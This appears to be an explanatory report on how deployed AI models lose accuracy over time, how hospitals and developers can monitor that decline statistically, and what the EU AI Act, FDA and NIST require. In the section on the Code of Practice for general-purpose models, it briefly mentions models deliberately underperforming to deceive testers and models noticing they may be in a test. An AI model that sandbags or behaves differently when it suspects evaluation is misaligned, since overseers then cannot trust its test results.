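Changes in equipment and software often have a known date. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied a hospital that changed its record-keeping system in 2008. The AUC of one model for predicting deaths, trained on older records, fell by 0.29 after the change. When they grouped the raw record fields into clinical concepts, it fell by only 0.06, so most of the original loss came from changes in how staff recorded patients' conditions rather than changes in the patients. *Key Technology Considerations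 in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review for radiologists, also lists new imaging equipment, workflows and patient groups as reasons why accuracy declines.

A model can also change the data it is later scored on. Of every 1,000 patients at the city hospital, 100 would deteriorate without help. The alert model catches 80 of them and raises 90 false alarms. Suppose the nurses respond to every alert and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of them after an alert. The measured catch rate drops from 80% to 67%, below the required 75%, and the share of correct alerts falls from 47% to 24%. The model works as well as before, but its scores fall because the records don't include the 40 deteriorations the nurses prevented.

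Retraining on those records would make the problem worse, because patients with typical warning signs now deteriorate half as often. The new model learns that the signs are less dangerous and sends fewer alerts. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this loop with intensive-care records from two US health systems in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. After one round of retraining, the specificity of a model for predicting deaths fell by 9% to 39% at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. The size of the effect may differ in a real hospital.

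The hospital could get data unaffected by the alerts by withholding them for a random group of patients, but few doctors would accept that. It could instead record what the nurses did after each alert, or ask doctors to judge from the readings at the time whether the alert was justified. Neither method fully shows what would have happened without the alert.

The fourth cause, a change by the supplier, matters most for language models, because the supplier usually runs them on its own servers.

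### How often do models get worse?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure how models age across several industries. They used 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics and 15 US airports, and the prices of 11 shares. They tried four standard models on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), boosted trees and a neural network.

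They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. For each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the mean squared error on the later data by the mean squared error at the time of training. A ratio of 2 means a typical error is about 41% larger.

Performance got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, or about 116 of them. The paper does not define how large a rise counts as degradation, so the 91% indicates how common ageing was but not how serious. The patterns are more informative:

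- Some models barely changed for several years.
- In others, the error rose gradually.
- Some stayed accurate for a year or so and then failed abruptly.
- Sometimes the typical error stayed low but the spread between deployments grew, so a model trained in March might still do well a year later and one trained in June might not.
- Errors sometimes rose and fell with the seasons, even in forecasts of waits under an hour.
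- In a few cases they clustered around several separate levels.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a different phenomenon from drift in the data. Their best evidence is that a neural network failed abruptly on a dataset where a linear model stayed accurate. This shows that drift is not sufficient to cause ageing, but it is still necessary, because a fixed model's expected error cannot change if cases keep coming from the same distribution. The researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the value to be predicted, but gradual changes could still have occurred in the datasets they kept.

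Models differ in how well they handle values outside their training range. Suppose a share traded between $80 and $100 in the training year. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict more than $100. If the price climbs to $150, the forest's prediction is at least $50 too low, while a linear rule that predicts roughly today's price for tomorrow still works.

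*Wild-Time* covers classification rather than forecasting. Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The table gives accuracy, except for deaths in hospital, for which it gives the AUC as a percentage.

| Task | Held-back cases from the training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of students in school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
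| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news story, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Even that is not typical, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially. Accuracy can also recover as a model ages. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

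### Do the most accurate models age fastest?

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares types of neural network on the same portraits. The best convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, averaged 92.8% on the period they were trained on and about 79.0% on later years. The simplest network, which has no built-in spatial structure, fell only from 69.3% to about 62%. Holzinger and Colletti infer that the features that best separate the classes in one period are the first to lose their meaning, and that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after deployment.

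A buyer has less reason to worry than this suggests, because the convolutional networks were still about 17 points more accurate on later years. Guessing would get 50%, and they lost about a third of their margin over guessing, slightly less than the simplest network did. The pattern was similar for predicting star ratings from product reviews, where the models with the lowest initial error got worse fastest but on average remained slightly better than the steadiest of the models trained on the reviews. The order changed only at the longest gaps, and on the portraits every model was then close to guessing.

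Most models lost only about 3 points of AUC when sorting research papers into seven subjects. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the pretrained language model they were all built on had already learned the vocabulary of the later papers. If so, the small loss is weak evidence of how well the models would handle terms coined after pretraining.

Other recent studies compare a model left unchanged with one that developers keep updating. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month. In a fraud-detection test, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that F1 scores fell by 24% to 30% over four successive periods. Retrained models scored higher throughout but also declined. The best of them fell from 0.30 to 0.22, while the original model fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

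Part of that advantage may not come from more recent training data. The model that scored 0.30 in the first period had been trained on data from the third, which no bank could have had at the time. Models trained on data from the fourth period also ranked cases best in every earlier period, perhaps because those data were more varied.

If their records are dated, developers can run such tests before deployment by training on the older records and testing on the newer ones. A random split mixes the two, and *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting shifts, warns that this can overstate robustness. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a dataset collected at a single moment cannot show drift however developers split it. Most security benchmarks have this limitation.

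### Did ChatGPT get worse?

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code and medical exam questions. Performance fell on some tasks and rose on others. Most of the attention went to GPT-4's results on prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June.

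Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI Snake Oil) that every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can distinguish primes from composites. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers.

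This criticism is right about the original test. But in a revised version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou used both primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers are prime, giving the same answer every time scores 50%, so only the June result looks like guessing. The researchers partly attribute the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

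That explanation fits the criticism's more general point that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence of lost capability, but users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. A company whose software sends the same prompt every day loses accuracy whether the model has lost the ability or just needs a different prompt, but a new prompt can help only if the model still has the ability.

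Customers also need to know when a system has changed. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but he complained in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* that nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation every few months. Outsiders can partly make up for missing release notes by asking a system the same questions repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with questions from 21 benchmarks, monthly and in some cases daily.

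### The same model on faulty servers

The accuracy of a fixed version of a model can still change, because its answers also depend on the infrastructure that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

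Anthropic's own evaluations did not clearly show the decline that users were reporting. A fault in 0.8% of requests is easy to miss in a small sample. Among 200 randomly chosen answers, fewer than two would be affected on average, and there is a 20% chance that none would be. Some users also had much worse service than average, because later requests from the same user tended to go to the same server.

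### Watching inputs and outputs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST document, draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Checking whether accuracy has changed belongs under functionality. Workshop participants reported difficulty detecting drift, setting baselines and deciding how large a deviation should trigger action. Their comments are good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but do not show how often deployed systems get worse.

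Monitoring usually starts with the inputs, because they are available immediately. Each week, the hospital can compare the alert model's input readings with those from a reference period. If the new laboratory software reports a value in different units, the average will jump the same day.

However, a change in inputs need not lower accuracy. In Vela and colleagues' experiment, some models' errors hardly changed for years despite downward drift in the clinic data and large seasonal shifts in the weather. Large samples also make trivial changes look important. With a million records in each period and a standard deviation of 18 years, a rise in patients' average age from 61.0 to 61.2 is about eight standard errors. The rise is certainly real but almost certainly harmless. Accuracy can also change when inputs stay steady, because the correct answer for a given input can change.

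The system's output also needs monitoring. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often a system declines to answer, how often people override it, and how many incidents occur, weighted by severity. For the alert model, the hospital could track the share of patients who set off an alert. If that share drops from 17% to 11%, the hospital still needs labelled cases to tell whether patients have become healthier or the model is missing more sick ones.

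Counting complaints is a weak substitute for measuring accuracy. A participant at one of NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A rise in complaints is a reason to investigate, but the number of complaints doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

### Scoring a labelled sample

To measure accuracy, someone has to establish the right answers for a random sample of recent cases. Suppose a model has been 95% accurate and doctors check 200 cases a week. The standard error of one week's accuracy is

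√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

If accuracy falls to 92%, the expected number of errors in the weekly sample rises from 10 to 16. That change is about two standard errors, which is barely detectable in a single week. After four weeks there are 800 cases and the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the same fall is nearly four standard errors and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

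The sample must include patients who did not set off an alert, because reviewing only the alerts cannot find patients the system missed. The sample also needs to be larger when the outcome is rare. If 10% of patients deteriorate, a sample of 200 contains about 20 who do, and the standard error of an 80% catch rate is 9 percentage points. Combining four weeks of samples only reduces it to 4.5 points, so the hospital might not notice a fall from 80% to 75%.

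### Limiting false alarms

Checking every week can cause false alarms. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever the model gets 16 or more of the 200 cases wrong. Even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed, this will happen by chance in about 4% of weeks, so the hospital has roughly a 90% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Sequential tests reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence from week to week. A common one, called CUSUM, can compare the hypothesis that accuracy is still 95% with the hypothesis that it has fallen to 92%. An error is 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6 times as likely under the lower accuracy, so each error multiplies the evidence for a fall by 1.6. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.92 / 0.95, or about 0.97. A week with 16 errors in 200 cases multiplies the evidence by

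1.6¹⁶ × (0.92 / 0.95)¹⁸⁴ ≈ 5

and an ordinary week with 10 errors multiplies it by about a quarter. The evidence starts at 1, and the hospital resets it to 1 whenever it falls below that. Otherwise, a long run of good weeks would delay the detection of a later fall.

The hospital now has to choose how high the evidence must rise before it triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 500 and independent cases, an unchanged model will cause a false alarm at most once every 500 weeks on average. If accuracy falls and each week brings 16 errors, the evidence rises to about 5, 25, 127 and 640, so the alarm comes in the fourth week. A threshold of 20 would trigger the alarm in the second week, but false alarms could then come as often as once every 20 weeks on average. Pan and colleagues therefore advise choosing a method by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from delay.

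A gradual decline should be measured against a fixed baseline. A model that loses half a point of accuracy a month never looks much worse than the month before, but after a year it has lost 6 points. For this reason, *dashi* recommends thresholds based on trends.

It helps to check a language model's accuracy on both a sample of real work and a fixed set of private questions. If the score on the fixed questions falls, the model or the software around it has probably changed. If only accuracy on real work falls, the users' requests or the right answers are more likely to have changed. The fixed questions have to cover the kinds of work users do, or a fault could affect that work without changing the score.

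### When the right answers come late

The weekly calculation depends on labels arriving promptly. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that labels are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If labels take 12 weeks to arrive and the test needs four weeks of labelled cases, the hospital learns of a drop in accuracy 16 weeks after it begins. At 1,000 cases a week, a drop of 3 percentage points causes about 480 extra errors in that time.

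This delay is easy to overlook when testing models of loan default. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates such models year by year from 2010 to 2018 and uses each year's results to decide on updates for the next. This is more realistic than a random split, but many loans issued in December will not have been repaid or gone into default by January, so a real lender would have to decide with much less information.

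Labels that arrive early can also be unrepresentative. A borrower can default on a three-year loan within months, but usually takes three years to finish repaying it. Defaults are therefore overrepresented among recent loans with a known outcome. A lender can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age, for example by counting defaults within the first six months. However, this measures something narrower than the model was built to predict.

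### What to do when accuracy falls

NIST's playbook advises organisations to set acceptable performance limits in advance and decide how to correct a system when it exceeds them. The four available remedies suit different causes.

| Remedy | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The world or the equipment has changed, and recent labels are available | The new model may fail where the old one worked |
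| Rollback to an earlier version | Accuracy fell after an update | It does not help if the world has changed |
| Narrowing the operating envelope | The errors are concentrated in cases that staff can identify | People have to handle the excluded cases |
| Withdrawal | No available version meets the requirements | The work has to continue without the system |

Developers who retrain a system to restore its accuracy have to choose how much old data to keep. In Vela and colleagues' weather data, a neural network trained on three months had higher peak errors than one trained on a full year, because its training data did not cover every season. But a longer history includes more outdated cases. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares clinical models at two US health systems. When the researchers trained models at one and tested them at the other, the model trained only on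 the latest year lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, compared with 2.6% for their own method, which is designed to resist drift. Another method lost only 1.8% in eight years, but its worst-case performance was the weakest at the start, so a slow decline alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

Training on new data can also erase what a model learned from old data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training on all past years at once with training on one period after another. Training one period at a time gave higher accuracy on later research papers (50.3%, compared with 45.9% for ordinary training) but lower accuracy on later satellite images (44.3%, compared with 54.1%).

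A higher average can hide this damage. Suppose the old model is wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients, and a retrained one corrects 50 of those errors but makes 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, but if all 30 new errors affect patients on one ward, the hospital may still be right to reject the retrained model. Before switching, developers should test the new model on cases that the old one got right, and run both on live cases without acting on the new one's output. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have mostly avoided automatic retraining because of such risks.

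Rollback is quicker and needs no new labels. When a configuration change caused stray Thai and Chinese characters, Anthropic fixed the fault by reversing the change. A customer can return to an earlier version of a language model only if the supplier still offers it. The tools and documents used with the model may also have changed, so an old version needs retesting even if it passed every test a year ago.

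Narrowing the range of conditions in which a system is used works well when accuracy has fallen in only some of them. Suppose overall accuracy has dropped from 95% to 92% because the model gets only 65% right on a new ward with 10% of the patients. Excluding that ward restores accuracy to 95% across the remaining patients while developers collect data from it. If the errors are spread evenly over all wards, excluding any of them doesn't change the error rate.

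Withdrawing the system is the only safe choice when it falls below its requirements and the other remedies would take too long. But withdrawal is practical only if people can still do the work without the system. If a hospital has cut its routine checks because it relies on the alerts, switching them off could put patients at greater risk than leaving a weakened model in place for another week. The hospital would have to restore the checks first, which requires staff who remember how to do them.

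## What must developers show under laws and standards?

The hospital and the seller have agreed how accurate the alert model must be and when to switch it off, but regulators also have a say. The European Union's AI Act makes accuracy a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain AI, and NIST publishes methods for voluntary use. All three call for evidence that a system works, but none sets a general minimum for how well it must work.

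### Three duties in the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers, the Act's word for companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article does not say which metric to choose, so the seller could truthfully declare 90% accuracy at the rural hospital even though six out of seven alerts there are false.

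Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. This wording fits the alert model poorly, because nurses who act on correct alerts prevent deteriorations and so distort the records used for retraining, even though the alerts were not biased. A seller who retrains once a year and releases each version separately could also argue that the model does not "continue to learn". Article 10 may fill part of this gap, because it requires providers to look for biases in their data that could affect health and safety, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

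The main purpose of Article 10 is to make the data fit the use. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. They must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. A seller with records from one city hospital can therefore add rural records or restrict the intended purpose to large city hospitals. The second choice is legitimate, and it makes the operating envelope a legal commitment.

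The Act's preamble gives providers an incentive to collect the right data. Under *Recital 122*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, authorities should presume that a provider meets the relevant data requirement if its training and test data reflect the intended setting. The presumption covers only that requirement, which is sensible because a model can learn a shortcut even from perfectly representative data, as one could have done from Mount Sinai's inpatient and emergency X-rays.

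Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Much of the data will have to come from hospitals, because the provider cannot see which patients deteriorated. The article does not specify a technique, so a provider could use a weekly labelled sample, a sequential test or something weaker.

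### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement;
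- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

The law firm Cooley lists medical devices in the second group. The alert model would belong there if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is likely for software that guides treatment.

The standards matter because "appropriate" is vague. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which follows it complies with the requirement, and it is up to them to prove otherwise. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness.

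| Subject | Standard | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project began on August 4, 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project began on August 4, 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records the two dates for EN 18286. The standard changes rather little for accuracy, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European bodies that wrote the standard, claims that it "changes everything". It specifies how a company should organise, control and document its work, so a seller can follow it and still have no agreed way to measure a catch rate.

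The dataset entry comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary by Luxembourg's standards authorities. The starting date for accuracy comes from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, which gives the same date for robustness. The committee had already worked on both subjects by then, since DIN also lists a joint project on them from May 2025.

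The timetable is still tight. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that EN 18286 would go out for public comment within weeks. The Official Journal cited the standard roughly a year later, even though the bodies had agreed to skip the final vote on standards that got a positive response. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its draft has to be ready for comment by about the end of 2026 to help providers meet the December 2027 deadline, or by the autumn of 2027 for medical devices. Skipping the vote also means that the committee will deal with comments on a draft only in the next version.

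Even a finished accuracy standard is unlikely to set a catch rate for the seller to reach. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and will not be specific to any sector.

Guidance on monitoring will also come late. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first deadline and eleven months before the second. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines on the high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management.

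Medical device companies can't yet be sure how much of the Act will apply to them. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. It also moved machinery to another part of Annex I, which Cooley says frees it from most of the high-risk provisions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would reform the medical device rules and amend the same annex. If devices were moved as machinery was, device law would again mainly govern their accuracy.

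### What the code for general-purpose models asks

Articles 10, 15 and 72 concern high-risk systems. The Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers meet them. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers only the most capable models, which could pose risks on a very large scale.

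Companies that sign this chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result is correct for the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method, such as the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct repairs. External validity has the same meaning as in NIST's framework. Reproducibility means others get consistent results when they use the same data, code and conditions.

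The companies also commit to eliciting a model's full abilities during testing and to reducing the chance that it deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly. This addresses the problem that Apollo Research and OpenAI encountered when their models mentioned that they might be in a test. However, no existing technique can guarantee that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test, so the code's demand for external validity is best read as a duty to argue that results will hold outside the test and to disclose any doubts about this.

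### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a medical device, but an AI model may need retraining every year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company may then make the changes in the plan without another submission. Under the FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should have three parts.

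The first part describes the planned modifications. The alert model's seller might propose to retrain it once a year on new records, and to adjust it when a hospital buys different analysers. The seller has to say whether each change will apply to every hospital or only some.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the seller will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. It includes the criteria the new version must meet. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

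A plan can't extend the device to a new purpose. A plan could cover retraining the alert model on newer records from adult wards, but selling it for children's wards would require a new review. An update that fails the plan's tests can't be released unless it goes through the ordinary process.

How much this protects patients depends on how well the company and the FDA choose the criteria. Suppose the plan allows each version's catch rate to be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's. Six yearly updates could then lower the rate from 80% to 74%, which is below the hospital's requirement, without breaching the plan. A fixed minimum of 75% would prevent this. If the criteria covered only average performance, an update that harmed patients on one ward could also pass.

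A change control plan covers changes the company makes to the model, but accuracy can also fall when the company changes nothing. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered metrics, data sources, what should trigger a closer look, and how companies respond when performance declines. The request was for discussion and created no new duties, so it is better evidence of what the agency considers unsolved than of what it expects sellers to do.

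### NIST's two drafts

NIST has published two documents that go further into method. Both are voluntary, and NIST announced both as initial public drafts.

The first is AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The announcement mentions no final version. The draft arranges its advice in three groups:

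1. Evaluators define what they want to find out and select benchmarks that suit it.
2. They design the test protocol, record its settings, run the tests and look for bugs.
3. They analyse the results statistically, share the details and qualify their claims.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes some of the practices in more detail. The protocol should allow fair comparisons and have external validity. The statistical analysis should account for variation between runs and between test items, which NIST AI 800-3 shows how to separate. Evaluators should consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and the draft lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Following all these practices would have prevented several of the problems described earlier, such as comparing GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores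 from different harnesses.

The second document, AI 200-2, is meant for all types of AI system. Its method is called the TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an organisation starts from its own objectives and builds an assessment in four stages. The assessment consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

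For the alert model, an Event could be a month of running the model silently on live patients, and a Tool could be a questionnaire for the nurses. The resulting data might feed one Block on missed deteriorations and another on workload. This is an illustration, and NIST might divide the work differently. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from ANSI, which coordinates US standards, contrasts the approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". Comments closed only on October 6, 2026, so NIST probably won't publish a final version soon.

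A careful hospital that designs its own assessment can draw on what it knows about its patients and staff, but a seller with the same freedom can choose easy Events. A buyer comparing two sellers that each report a completed TEVV-Athlon would learn little without reading what each had tested.

### Should the benchmark draft say more about reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues, who built the dashboard of agent reliability, think AI 800-2 neglects reliability, which is half of NIST's own base criterion. They point out in their comment that the draft concentrates on capability and mentions robustness mainly in passing. They want reliability to be a standard objective of evaluation, with its own design principle in the protocol.

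Evaluators would apply the same kinds of test the dashboard uses, and report worst cases and the severity of failures alongside the average. The researchers also want people who make claims about an agent to state whether it is meant to assist a person or act alone.

They object in particular that the draft presents the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, because they consider repeated runs essential. But the trade-off is real. Suppose a tester has a budget of 500 runs for an agent with a 70% success rate, and half of the variation in results is between tasks and half between runs of the same task. Running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points for accuracy on tasks of that kind, while running 100 tasks five times each gives 3.5 points. However, running each task only once can't show whether the agent is consistent, so the researchers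 are right that a tester who cares about consistency must repeat some tasks. One compromise is to run 400 tasks once and 25 of them another four times, which keeps the standard error at about 2.3 points and gives a rough idea of consistency.

Adding the researchers' tests to AI 800-2 would improve it, but five runs in one afternoon measure only an agent's short-term variation. The lifetime part of NIST's definition would still require monitoring, because a benchmark doesn't cover it.

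### One hospital model under all three

Suppose the seller wants to offer the alert model in the United States and, after August 2028, in Europe. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but assume the FDA treats this model as a device. AI 200-2 applies to the alert model, but AI 800-2 does not, because the alert model is not a language model.

| | Before release | After an update |
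|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Declared accuracy and metrics, data that suit the intended hospitals, a monitoring plan | Evidence that the model still complies, and a new assessment if the change is substantial |
| FDA | Evidence that the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale; a change plan if the seller wants one | Results that meet the plan's criteria, or a new submission for a significant change outside the plan |
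| NIST AI 200-2 | An assessment built around the hospital's own objectives, if anyone chooses to do one | Nothing compulsory |

The EU and US rules on updates are more alike than they look. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider could therefore base much of the European documentation on the American change plan, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether this rule covers a model retrained only once a year.

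According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model on the European market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives sellers a reason not to update old models. After a few years of drift, leaving a model unchanged could be worse for patients than updating it, and the Act's monitoring duties might not apply to the model either.

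Each regime also leaves open how many patients a test needs. Suppose the seller has to show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 75%, and the true rate is 80%. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 440 patients who deteriorate. In the city hospital, where one patient in ten deteriorates, that takes about 4,400 admissions. In the rural hospital, where one in fifty does, it would take 22,000, or a little over seven years at 3,000 admissions a year. The seller would have replaced the model several times by then.

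Eight similar rural hospitals could together collect the same evidence in eleven months. This is a good reason to place the duty to monitor on the provider, as Article 72 does, since only the provider deals with all eight. The pooled figure could still hide one hospital where the model fails, so each hospital should at least check for a large drop in performance at its own site.

### Should the rules give numbers?

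Developers complain that they can't tell when they have done enough. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the AI Act does not clearly define the terms in Article 15. In practice, this leaves some requirements to developers' judgement. *Article 15*, a checklist by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no question on whether a company has documented its error rates, but it puts the question of whether accuracy thresholds suit the intended use on a separate list of those that require judgement in context.

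The usual reply is that the right threshold depends on the use. Suppose the alert model misses 20 of 100 deteriorating patients. If nurses still make their routine rounds and notice 90% of the patients it missed, two go unnoticed. If the hospital has cut the rounds because it trusts the alerts, all 20 go unnoticed. The model catches 80% of deteriorating patients in both cases, so a legal minimum of 75% would allow both arrangements and one of 85% would forbid both, even though the second does ten times as much harm.

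NIST takes a similar position in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a planned international standard. According to the outline, validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation's specific requirements. NIST adds that results hold only for a limited time and that methods are changing too fast for detailed technical rules.

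This reply is a convincing defence of the Act, which covers everything from hiring software to medical devices, but a weaker argument for having no numbers anywhere. Someone can set a threshold for one use, as the hospital did when it asked for a 75% catch rate four hours ahead, and an FDA change plan shows that a regulator can review such criteria case by case. Without fixing the numbers themselves, rules could also require the seller to write down the threshold before testing, name the hospitals and dates behind the result, and give its margin of error. Article 15 already makes the seller declare an accuracy level, but its text does not require any of those three details.
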